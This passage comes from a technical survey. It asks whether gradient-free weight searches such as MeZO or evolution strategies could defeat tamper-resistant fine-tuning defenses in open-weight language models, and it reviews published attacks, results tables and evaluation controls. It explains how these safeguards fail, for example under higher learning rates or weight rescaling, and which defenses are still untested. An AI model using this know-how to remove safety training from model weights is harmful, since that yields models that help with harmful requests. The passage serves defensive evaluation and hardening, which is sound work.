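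- **A smaller search space.** Perturbing fewer weights does less damage, so the search can use a wider radius. This helps only if the chosen weights include a way out.
- **A different objective.** A plateau belongs to one loss on one kind of data. BECON gives extra weight to the harmful examples whose loss changes most, which flattens the steepest parts of its training set, but Nguyen and colleagues warn that protection may weaken for harmful behaviour unlike that data. A score for complete answers might also vary where the average prediction loss does not. If every perturbed model refuses, however, a score that records only success or failure gives no signal at all.

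First-order methods can also exploit a smaller search space and use different data, so the wide radius is the only one of these advantages specific to gradient-free search.

On a perfectly flat plateau, MeZO would measure a difference of zero and leave the weights unchanged. An evolution strategy with normalized scores would move them at random, because normalization would turn tiny rounding differences between scores into full-sized steps. With the learning rate and population size that Hoy and colleagues used, drifting 0.1 in one chosen direction would take about 530,000 generations. By then the typical weight would have moved by about 0.1, which is more than most weights in a language model can tolerate.

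### Predictions and tests

Each prediction below assumes that the defense works mainly through the mechanism listed in its row. A real defense may combine several mechanisms, as BECON does with plateaus and curvature.

| Mechanism | Prediction for gradient-free search | Experiment that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Backward blocking | The harmful loss falls about as fast as on the unprotected model. | Run the same zeroth-order method on both models with the same seeds and data, and compare the slopes at each step. |
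| Curvature inflation | The search diverges or stalls at settings that work on the original model. Changing only weights outside the rescaled layers restores progress, with or without gradients. | Measure how much random noise raises the loss before and after rescaling, at several radii. Then compare both kinds of optimizer with the rescaled layers trainable and fixed. |
| Coupling | For the same reduction in harmful loss, the benign loss rises at least as much as with SGD. | Plot one loss against the other for both methods, first with the harmful loss as the objective and then with both losses. |
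| Plateau | A narrow search does no better than backpropagation and may stall sooner. A wide search damages the model before it finds a way out, unless there are many. | Add random noise at a range of radii, and record whether the harmful loss starts to fall before the benign loss rises sharply. |

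## What experiments on weight defenses show so far

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have tested a gradient-free weight search against a model that a developer has hardened against fine-tuning. None appears to have tried finite-difference methods such as MeZO and SPSA, evolution strategies or random search against TAR, SEAM, SpecDef, the Unidirectional Safety Gate or immunization. The available evidence is indirect. Most of it comes from attacks that use gradients, and a little comes from researchers who used zeroth-order training to build safeguards.

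### What the published attacks leave out

The papers that introduce these defenses often describe a wider range of attackers than they test. Tamirisa and colleagues assume an attacker with unrestricted access to change the weights directly, but they test only fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues let the attacker choose any optimizer for the exposed weights, but they use only AdamW. A zeroth-order optimizer fits both descriptions, but neither group tests one.

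Some experiments come close to the missing test, a gradient-free search over the weights of a defended model. In *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a gradient-free random search as a control in one experiment on language models. But the search chooses text to add to the training examples, and backpropagation then trains the weights as usual. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) show that some safeguards also weaken under attacks they call gradient-free, but these attacks involve no optimization.

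### Zeroth-order training on safety objectives

Two groups have used zeroth-order methods for defense, and their results give some idea of how well such methods handle safety-related objectives. In *Downgrade to Upgrade*, Lang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained seven-billion-weight language models to forget the text of the Harry Potter books. Before any attempt to restore the text, the model trained with a zeroth-order method retained more of it than models trained with gradients, and had lost more of the knowledge it was supposed to keep. In *Aligned but Fragile*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that zeroth-order training converged too slowly and unsteadily to replace ordinary safety training, so they use it only for a few steps at the end.

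These models had no defense against the training, and the researchers were free to tune their methods. If zeroth-order training was hard to use even under those conditions, an attacker should not expect it to work easily on a hardened model. However, removing a safeguard may be easier than installing one. Liu and colleagues report that adding small amounts of random noise to the weights can substantially weaken the refusals of ordinary safety-trained models. They did not test tamper-resistant models, whose developers train them specifically to withstand changes to their weights.

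Lang and colleagues also compared the final weights that different optimizers produced. They mixed the weights of two trained models in varying proportions and measured how much each mixture retained. Mixtures of a model trained with Adam and one trained with a cruder gradient method performed about as well as the originals. Mixtures of the Adam model and the zeroth-order model performed worse, which suggests that the two lay in separate regions of low loss.

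This is the best experimental reason to think that a gradient-free attack might behave differently from a gradient-based one. A search that ends up elsewhere may avoid the parts of the loss that a defense such as TAR has shaped. But the zeroth-order model had also learned its task less well, so the separation could partly reflect unfinished training or random drift. Hoy and colleagues saw no separation between models trained with an evolution strategy and models trained with reinforcement learning, even though the evolution strategy had moved the weights much farther.

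### Ordinary fine-tuning at other learning rates

In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control*, Rosati and colleagues attacked ten earlier safeguards with AdamW, changing little except the learning rate. Most were unlearning methods, and the attack was meant to restore the hazardous biology knowledge they had removed. The table shows the average number of steps, over three random seeds, that five of the protected models needed to exceed 60% accuracy on a biology test. The percentages in the middle column are the accuracy of models that had not exceeded 60% after 510 steps.

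| Safeguard | Accuracy before the attack | Lowest learning rate | 5 times higher | 30 times higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Llama-3.1-8B) | 48.2% | 93 steps | 30 steps | 10 steps |
| RMU (scrambles hidden states on hazardous text) | 25.9% | Not reached (55.8%) | 40 steps | 23 steps |
| RepNoise (pushes harmful hidden states toward noise) | 32.5% | Not reached (46.8%) | 40 steps | 33 steps |
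| NPO-SAM (unlearns under small weight changes) | 27.5% | Not reached (45.6%) | 73 steps | 63 steps |
| TAR (trains against simulated attacks) | 29.0% | Not reached (30.7%) | 126 steps | 66 steps |
| Deep Ignorance (filters the pretraining data) | 40.8% | Not tested | Not tested | 126 steps |

At the highest learning rate, all ten models passed 60% accuracy within 20 to 126 steps. Testing a defense at only one learning rate can be misleading, as the results for TAR show. At the lowest rate, 510 steps raised accuracy by less than two percentage points, so TAR looked almost perfect. At a rate five times higher, the attack succeeded after about 125 steps, a quarter of the 500 that TAR's developers give as an example of a reasonable attack budget.

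The gradients of these models were therefore informative enough to attack them, so a gradient-free success would reveal little about whether the defenses had masked anything. A gradient-free attack would also take far more computation. With TAR, 66 gradient steps take about as much computation as 130 to 260 forward passes on batches of the same size. MeZO's standard run of 20,000 steps takes 40,000 such passes, or roughly 150 to 300 times as much.

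Rosati and colleagues' results also show how comparing the two kinds of optimizer can mislead. Suppose an evaluator had attacked TAR with AdamW at only the lowest learning rate, and a well-tuned zeroth-order method had then done better. By the rule that Carlini and colleagues proposed for image classifiers, this would look like strong evidence of masked gradients, when the actual cause would be a badly tuned gradient attack.

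Other details of an attack can matter as much as the learning rate. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024), as described by Zloczower and colleagues, re-examined TAR and RepNoise. Repeating an attack with different random seeds sometimes overturned the original conclusions, as did changing the training software, learning-rate schedule, prompt format or fine-tuning data. A zeroth-order run usually differs from a published gradient attack in several of these respects, and its choice of directions adds more randomness. One successful run would therefore show that the safeguard can fail, but not that avoiding gradients was the reason.

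### Longer training

The 72 runs by Zloczower and colleagues, described earlier, used the same 9,000 harmful examples three times. The researchers saved 21 versions of each model along the way and measured its harmfulness and general capability. Every defended model ended more harmful than it began. On a scale from 0 to 1, the increases averaged 0.372 and ranged from 0.022 to 0.520.

Most defended models became harmful during the first pass through the data, at about the same stage as the undefended ones. In some cases the attack also improved the model's general ability. Llama-2-7B defended with Vaccine, which trains refusals while disturbing the hidden states, had a harmfulness of 0.013 at release. After an attack at the highest learning rate, its harmfulness reached 0.393 and its average score on four tests of general ability rose from 45.1% to 53.7%.

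Before running these attacks, Zloczower and colleagues surveyed fifteen defenses and predicted the outcome from the defenses' training objectives. Each objective protects the model under limited conditions, such as a bounded change to the weights, a short simulated attack, or a conflict between harmful and benign learning at the released weights. Nothing maintains the protection once further training moves the model outside those conditions.

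This argument does not depend on gradients, so it also applies to gradient-free search. An evolution strategy would soon leave any small protected neighbourhood. But most of its movement is irrelevant to the task, so a defense that works up to a certain distance along the harmful gradient could still work after a random walk many times as long.

Zloczower and colleagues ran each combination of model, defense and learning rate only once, and used one dataset for all the attacks. They tested Booster, which flattens the harmful loss in much the same way as BECON, but not TAR, SEAM or SpecDef. Their results show that fine-tuning attacks keep making progress against several kinds of defense, which is weak evidence that those defenses leave a usable slope for other optimizers too.

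### Immunized models and unexpected attackers

Li and colleagues examined four immunization methods, mostly on image models. Three of the tests used Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures from text. The developer tries to stop it from learning a particular artist's style, and the attacker fine-tunes it on pictures in that style. Li and colleagues measure the protection by comparing how well the original and immunized models learn:

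protection = 100 × (result from the original − result from the immunized model) / result from the original

If the original model reaches a similarity of 0.50 to the artist's style and the immunized model reaches 0.40, the protection is 20. A negative value means the immunized model learned the style better than the original did.

The table gives average protection across five artists for two of the methods, IMMA and CLAMP. Both train the model against simulated fine-tuning, and CLAMP is designed to resist thousands of fine-tuning steps.

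| Attack | IMMA | CLAMP |
|---|---|---|
| The attack used in the original evaluations | 20.0 | 29.5 |
| Different pictures and captions, with small changes to the pixels | 6.2 | 15.5 |
| Learning rate 10 times higher | 3.5 | 9.2 |
| Weights rescaled first, leaving the model's outputs unchanged | 8.1 | 9.6 |

A third method, MIMA, immunizes a model against several artists at once. Its average protection was 20.8 under the original attack and −5.3 at the higher learning rate.

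Anticipating the attacker's higher learning rate did not restore the protection. Li and colleagues rebuilt both defenses at three times the original learning rate, then attacked them at that rate. IMMA's average protection was 6.0, compared with 6.8 for the version built at the original rate. CLAMP's was 14.7, compared with 20.6.

The rescaling result is the most relevant to gradient-free search. Rescaling left the model's function and its loss at release unchanged but removed more than half of the protection. Much of the protection must therefore have come from how the weights represent the function. As with SpecDef, measuring only losses would not make a zeroth-order search immune to such effects.

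The fourth method is the condition-number defense by Amber Yijia Zheng and colleagues, the forerunner of BECON described earlier. It is designed to make an image classifier's features so badly conditioned that a new final layer learns slowly from them. Its original evaluation used SGD. When Li and colleagues switched to Adam, protection fell from 5.6 to 0.9 on a set of flower photographs and from 35.6 to 10.1 on a set of vehicle photographs.

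The choice of optimizer made a large difference against this defense, but gradient-free methods would probably not get the same benefit from Adam. Adam handles bad conditioning better by using a separate step size for each weight, but Dbouk and colleagues showed that this adjustment almost disappears with zeroth-order estimates. A zeroth-order attacker would therefore be closer to one using SGD, the optimizer against which this defense worked best.

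Li and colleagues also report that CLAMP gives weaker protection on three language models. But their most detailed evidence concerns artistic styles and image categories, so it is better evidence of how narrowly these methods fit a simulated attacker than of how a hardened language model would respond to a new optimizer.

### Models that held or broke down

Some defenses did better than the overall pattern suggests. In the study by Zloczower and colleagues, the strongest result came from VAA, which trains a model to keep refusing under small, unfavourable changes to its weights. On the model Zephyr-7B, VAA kept harmfulness below 0.07 at every checkpoint and learning rate. But before the attack, the protected model scored only 42.5% on the capability tests, compared with 66.4% for the original. Guessing would score about 25% on most of these questions. At the highest learning rate, the attack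 reduced the protected model's score to 37.8%.

On another model, Qwen3-8B, VAA seemed to protect by destroying the model's capability. Harmfulness rose to 0.363 and then fell to 0.241, while capability dropped from 45.5% to 25.5%, about the level of guessing. CTRAP, which trains a model to collapse after harmful fine-tuning, caused much less damage on Zephyr. Capability fell only from 57.4% to 50.1% as harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521, so the attacker got a harmful model that still worked fairly well.

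Huang and colleagues provide further evidence from tests of three older defenses alongside their gate. The table shows the share of harmful requests that Llama-3.1-8B answered after fine-tuning on about 100 harmful examples. The model had answered no more than 4% before the attack.

| Defense | JailbreakBench | HarmfulBench | BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 37% | 78% |
| Booster | 62% | 10% | 43.5% |
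| RepNoise | 8% | Model broke down | Model broke down |
| Antibody | 0% | 13% | 7% |

Antibody, which combines a penalty like Booster's with extra training on refusals, held up well against a mild attack. The attack changed only the last five Transformer layers and used a single learning rate, and the results of Rosati and colleagues show that an attack's success can depend heavily on the learning rate.

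Filtering the pretraining data also slowed attackers down. In tests by Rosati and colleagues, the filtered model lasted longer than the other nine at the highest learning rate. This fits the idea that teaching a model missing knowledge is harder than uncovering knowledge that a safeguard has hidden. Gradient-free methods should be especially disadvantaged here, since their successes on language models have mostly relied on abilities learned in pretraining.

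In another test, Rosati and colleagues tried to restore an image generator's ability to produce nudity, and IMMA gave partial protection. After fine-tuning, a detector counted 311 instances of nudity in images from the unprotected model, 128 with IMMA and none with SpecDef, although SpecDef is the team's own defense.

A gradient-free test is more informative when a defense holds against a well-tuned gradient attack. If a zeroth-order search made VAA's version of Zephyr harmful without damaging it further, that would suggest the gradient attacks had missed a way to do so. A breakdown like the one on Qwen3 is harder to exploit, since a gradient-free search for lower harmful loss might well damage the model too.

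### The cost of restoring fast convergence

SpecDef held against every optimizer its inventors tried, as long as the multiplier was large enough. But Rosati and colleagues prove that such defenses can provide only limited security, because an attacker who understands them can restore fast training with a predictable amount of extra resources.

Rosati and colleagues first consider three ways a defender might slow gradient descent. Trapping the model in a bad local minimum is unreliable because such minima are rare in large networks and hard to find, and noisy optimizers can escape them. Moving the weights far from a harmful solution is difficult because pretraining has already brought them close to the solutions of many tasks. The remaining option is to raise the curvature. They show that, if the inputs are bounded and the network's other components are reasonably smooth, only the weight matrices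 can raise curvature without limit.

Let M be the largest singular value of any weight matrix in the defended model. The theorem states that an attacker can reduce it to

M^(1/k)

by using a model at most about k times as large that computes the same function. If M is 10,000, doubling the model's size reduces it to 100, and quadrupling the size reduces it to 10. If the defender squares M to 100 million, the attacker needs a model eight times as large, instead of four, to reach 10. The defender can raise the multiplier enormously, but the attacker's cost grows only with its logarithm.

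Experiments with the biology test agreed with this prediction. Models relearned the material within a few steps, but only once they were large enough. The researchers had only enough computing power to test Llama-3.1-8B with one rescaled layer, so the evidence for heavily defended language models comes mainly from the theorem.

Rosati and colleagues conclude that the same weakness affects any defense that works by slowing convergence. The theorem also provides a baseline for judging how much computation gradient-free search uses. Quadrupling a model's size roughly quadruples the computation per training step, whereas 1.5-SPSA used about 140 to 290 times as much computation as Adam on an ordinary task with no defense. Even if a zeroth-order search could get past SpecDef, another method would probably need less computation.

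The theorem does not cover the Unidirectional Safety Gate or SEAM, neither of which relies on raising the curvature. None of the independent fine-tuning studies described here tested either defense, so no established gradient-based attack would make a gradient-free result redundant. The gate is the clearer case for gradient-free search, because it blocks the backward pass, which a zeroth-order search never uses.

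## Using gradient-free search to test and harden defenses

A developer can run a gradient-free search on a defended model before release to test whether the defense only obstructs gradients. The result is weak evidence without controls, because such searches are slow and easy to misconfigure. The controls described here for weight searches are inferred from the checks that Carlini and colleagues recommend for image classifiers and from how the defenses work. No published evaluation appears to have used them together.

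### Comparing methods at equal computation

An attack of 500 AdamW steps takes about as much computation as 1,000 to 2,000 forward passes, which is enough for only 500 to 1,000 steps of MeZO. A standard MeZO run takes 20,000 steps, so MeZO would fail on almost any model at this budget. The evaluator should instead give both methods the 40,000 forward passes of a standard MeZO run. That is enough for 10,000 to 20,000 gradient steps, which is a realistic number. Carlini and colleagues point out that few plausible attackers could run 100 gradient steps but not 1,000.

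The most important control is to run the same search on the undefended model. Dividing the computation a method needs on the defended model by the computation it needs on the undefended one gives that method's slowdown, which corrects for zeroth-order methods being slower in general. Suppose AdamW reaches a given harmful loss on the undefended model after the equivalent of 200 forward passes but fails to reach it on the defended model after 40,000, so its slowdown is more than 200. If the zeroth-order search needs 30,000 passes on the undefended model and 33,000 on the defended one, its slowdown is 1.1, so the defense hardly affects it.

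Large slowdowns are much harder to measure for the zeroth-order search. With a budget of 300,000 passes, the evaluator in this example could not tell a slowdown of 11 from one of 1,000.

A second control checks the search itself. Carlini and colleagues advise testing any new attack on a deliberately insecure model. To do this for a weight search, the evaluator can take an ordinary model and change the software so that backpropagation returns zero gradients while the forward pass stays the same. AdamW should then make no progress, while the zeroth-order search should take the same steps as on the ordinary model, given the same seeds and data. If the search makes no progress on the modified model, its settings are wrong.

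Carlini and colleagues also suggest removing the protective part of a defense and leaving everything else. For the Unidirectional Safety Gate, this means keeping the cubic layer and inverse adapter but switching off the gate. Fine-tuning should then work normally. If it doesn't, something other than the gate is interfering with the attack.

### Measuring the loss around the released weights

Plots of the loss near the released weights can help explain why a search succeeded or failed. The evaluator moves the weights along a line in small steps and records the harmful and benign losses, using only forward passes. Plots along random directions show how much damage a typical probe does. A plot along the harmful gradient, if backpropagation returns one, shows how far an attack could follow it before the harmful loss stops falling. The developer can also plot the losses along the line back to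 the weights from before the defense.

The loss can rise along such a line even when the model is not well protected. In the toy version of SpecDef, the defended weights are 10,000 and 0.0001 and the original weights are 1 and 1. Both pairs multiply to 1, so they compute the same function. Halfway between them, the weights are about 5,000 and 0.5, which multiply to about 2,500, and the model breaks. An attacker could avoid this by taking a curved path.

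Varying the perturbation radius ρ adds information about distance. Liu and colleagues define a robustness gap, the average rise in the loss f when random noise v disturbs the weights θ:

gap(ρ) = E[f(θ + ρv)] − f(θ)

For a quadratic loss, doubling the radius should quadruple the gap. If it doesn't, the loss is not quadratic over that range, and a finite difference may give a different slope from backpropagation even if nothing obstructs the gradient. Noise at a large enough radius should break any model, so if the benign loss never rises, rounding is probably erasing the noise.

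The evaluator should also run the search at several radii. If the search beats gradient descent at every radius, including small ones, a blocked backward pass is a likely explanation. If it succeeds only at a large radius, the probes may be reaching past the edge of a plateau.

### Harmfulness and capability together

The evaluator needs to measure general capability as well as harmfulness, especially because gradient-free search moves the weights a long way in irrelevant directions. In *TamperBench*, one attack whose settings were chosen purely to maximize harmfulness lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, from 59% to 18%. *TamperBench* therefore counts only attacks that lower this accuracy by no more than 10% of its original value. Rosati and colleagues, by contrast, count a model's collapse as a success for the defense. Both choices are reasonable,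 but with a harmfulness score alone, the evaluator can't tell a model that still refuses from one that can no longer write sentences.

### Interpreting success and failure

The table assumes the evaluator has tuned the gradient-based attack over a range of learning rates. "Success" means the model becomes harmful and stays capable.

| Gradient attack on defended model | Gradient-free search on defended model | Same search on undefended model | Interpretation |
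|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | The safeguard can fail. Comparing slopes from backpropagation and finite differences can show whether the gradient was obstructed. |
| Fails | Fails | Succeeds | The defense slows this search too, by an amount the budget may be too small to measure. |
| Fails | Fails | Fails | The search was too weak to test the defense. |
| Succeeds | Either | Either | The safeguard has already failed, so the search adds little. |

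The result in the second row is the best a developer can hope for, but it is weak evidence of safety. The search may have used a radius that suited the undefended model but not the defended one, as would probably happen with SpecDef. It may have needed a different objective, such as one that combines the harmful and benign losses. Even a well-tuned search tests only one way of changing the weights.

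Random perturbation gives a clearer statistical result, but a narrow one. If an evaluator tries 3,000 random changes and none makes the model harmful, then with 95% confidence, fewer than 0.1% of such changes would. But if the share were exactly 0.1%, an attacker who tried 3,000 more would have a 95% chance of finding a change that works. The bound also applies only to noise of the size and shape tested. It does not cover an evolution strategy, which can make progress even when every perturbed model is worse than the current one.

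### What TamperBench covers

*TamperBench* is the most systematic test suite for tamper resistance so far, but it includes no gradient-free optimizer. Its main experiments cover 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights, including five defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Eight of its nine attacks use AdamW to fine-tune the model on harmful data, harmless data, French translations of harmful data, or data that teaches the model to obey certain jailbreak prompts. The ninth uses gradients to adjust the numbers that represent the prompt instead of the weights.

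For each fine-tuning attack on each model, the program Optuna tries 40 combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and the number of steps, using earlier scores to choose later combinations. Optuna searches over these few settings without gradients, but the attack still uses backpropagation to change the weights. In a side experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Optuna could also choose SGD or AdaFactor, which are first-order methods too, but the strongest attacks still used AdamW.

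For each of the 21 models, at least one attack raised harmfulness above 0.74 on a 0-to-1 scale while staying within the limit on capability loss. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12 compared with the undefended model, but the TAR model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45% for the original. *TamperBench* also applied seven defenses to three models, and none reliably withstood the attacks. These models mostly fail against ordinary gradient-based attacks, so gradient-free attacks on them would reveal little. The Unidirectional Safety Gate, SpecDef and SEAM, which *TamperBench* does not test, would be more informative targets.

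Researchers can add their own attacks to the framework, which then applies the same search over settings and the same tests. Computation is the main obstacle. The GRZO paper reports four to eight hours per run on an eight-GPU server, so 40 trials would take 7 to 13 days for one attack on one model. *TamperBench* skipped the search over settings for its prompt attack because each run took seven to eight times as much computation as fine-tuning. The framework also limits fine-tuning to 1,024 steps, far fewer than MeZO normally needs.

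### Adding zeroth-order steps to safety training

A developer can also use zeroth-order optimization to build a safeguard. It lowers the loss averaged over random weight changes, so it should favour refusals that survive such changes. Liu and colleagues tested this in *Aligned but Fragile* (May 2026) by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct on safety data for 100 ordinary SGD steps, followed by 10 zeroth-order steps, each averaging eight measurements.

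In one version, the zeroth-order steps changed only a few layers. Liu and colleagues tested each layer by adding noise to it and, separately, by storing it at lower precision. They chose the layers where these changes raised the safety loss most.

One zeroth-order step provably reduces the expected robustness gap if the learning rate is small enough and the ordinary gradient is exactly zero at the start. The smoothed loss can still have a slope where the ordinary loss has none, so the step can move the model toward a flatter region. But 100 steps of SGD rarely bring a language model to a point where the gradient is exactly zero, so the proof is more useful for understanding the method than for predicting its results.

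The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that Llama answered on HarmBench, a standard safety test. The last column is for the version that changed only selected layers.

| Disturbance | Original model | After 100 SGD steps | After 10 zeroth-order steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7 | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| Weights stored in 4 bits | 21.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Weights and activations in 4 bits | 25.7 | 14.7 | 12.3 |
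| Random noise in the weights | 16.7 | 12.0 | 10.7 |
| Random noise in the activations | 25.7 | 21.1 | 19.9 |

Ordinary training produced most of the improvement. The largest gain from the zeroth-order steps was a drop from 14.7% to 12.3%, or about seven answers if the test has 300 requests, as the reported rates suggest. Two other safety measures also improved in most of the disturbed conditions. The zeroth-order steps took 152 seconds, compared with 1,147 for the SGD stage, and used about a third as much memory.

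Zeroth-order steps that changed all the layers had almost no effect on resistance to weight noise. The rate of harmful answers on HarmBench stayed at 12.0%, and perplexity under the noise moved only from 21.7101 to 21.7099. With 4-bit weights, however, the rate of harmful answers fell from 9.0% to 6.7%. Because the model changed so little, some of that improvement could be due to chance differences in rounding. But 10 more SGD steps reduced harmful answers less than the 10 zeroth-order steps did, so extra training alone does not explain the gains.

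Liu and colleagues tested only noise and reduced precision, not harmful fine-tuning. A search needs only differences between losses, so it may still find a harmful direction in a model that keeps refusing after random changes. Their results therefore support zeroth-order training as a modest protection against accidental damage, but not yet as a defense against someone who has the weights and searches for harmful changes to them.

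### Training against simulated gradient-free attackers

A developer could try to resist such a search by simulating it during training, as TAR does with gradient-based attacks. TAR's training method would need little change, because its updates depend only on the attacked copy of the model, which any kind of attack can produce.

The difficulty is that a realistic attack takes a lot of compute. TAR's original inner loop takes 64 AdamW steps, equivalent to 128 to 256 forward passes. A standard MeZO run takes 40,000 forward passes, about 160 to 310 times as many at the same batch size. Based on Malladi and colleagues' timings, such a run would take 15 GPU-hours for a model with 13 billion weights. Repeating it for each of TAR's 750 training steps would take about 11,000 GPU-hours, even with only one simulated attack per step.

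A developer may be able to approximate the search with much less computation by using backpropagation, even if the simulated attacker cannot. On average, a zeroth-order search follows the gradient of a smoothed loss. When the loss is differentiable, this gradient equals the average of ordinary gradients computed at randomly perturbed copies of the weights. The developer could therefore take a few dozen steps along that average and then add random noise to imitate the search's drift. For an evolution strategy with the settings Hoy and colleagues used, 100 generations would add noise of about 0.0014 per weight. The approximation would take about as much computation as TAR itself, but nobody appears to have tested whether it prepares a model for a real search.

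The same idea could strengthen SEAM, which controls the angle between the harmful and benign gradients only at the released weights. A developer could average each gradient over perturbed weights at several radii, and train these smoothed gradients to oppose each other as well. This should make it harder for a search that uses large perturbations to bypass a trap that exists only near the released weights.

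Either method could produce a defense that resists only the simulated attacker. In *TamperBench*, for example, researchers tuned Booster's settings on Qwen3-8B against a weak attack with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data, and harmfulness after that attack fell from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, harmfulness was still at least 0.82 for every tuned defense they tried. A developer who trains against one kind of search should therefore test with another. They could, for instance, train against simulated MeZO runs and test with an evolution strategy at radii left out of training.

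### Filtering the pretraining data

A developer can avoid the problem of obstructed gradients by keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained several 6.9-billion-weight models on 550 billion tokens, and for some of them removed documents related to biological threats from the data. Their stronger filter dropped the roughly 8% of pretraining documents that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178. In the last stage of training, a weaker version used a small classifier to keep harmless documents that the list had flagged. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

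The models answered biology questions that serve as a harmless proxy for dangerous knowledge. Some of these questions are easy to guess, and always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. Three other models had answered 405 of them correctly without seeing the question. With those 405 removed, the unfiltered model scored 43.2% and the strongly filtered one 34.7%, compared with 25% for random guessing. When the models had to judge each answer separately, without seeing the alternatives, the filtered models scored about as well as random guessing.

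O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text for about 10,000 steps. They report that the filtered models resisted this better than models protected after pretraining, by more than a factor of ten. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not change the filtered models' scores, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's hidden states on harmful text.

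O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms. Their attack took 17 hours on two GPUs, about 0.2% of the GPU time needed to pretrain one model. They think good training data may be a bigger obstacle for an attacker, since the proxy dataset and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

The strongly filtered model resisted much less in tests by Rosati and colleagues. Their attack at the highest learning rate succeeded in about 126 steps. At a third of that rate, 510 steps raised the model's score only from 40.8% to 47.6%. The starting score suggests they used the full set of questions, so some of the gain may come from better guessing.

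Filtering failed more clearly when the prompt contained the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions, each easy to answer with a particular paper's abstract, and the filtered models did well when given that abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defenses withstood an attack that both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract. The model may add little in such cases, since a person who can find the text can also read it.

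Switching to a gradient-free optimizer should not help an attacker get around filtering, because the filtered model's gradients are already accurate and the model lacks the facts the attacker wants. Nobody appears to have published a test of such a search on a filtered model.

Filtering is less promising for general tendencies, such as toxicity or a willingness to comply with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues tested another group's models, whose training data had been filtered more broadly for harmful text, and found that they did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. They suggest that precise facts come from a small share of the training documents, while a model can show a general tendency without knowing such facts. Developers still have to rely on later training to prevent those behaviours.
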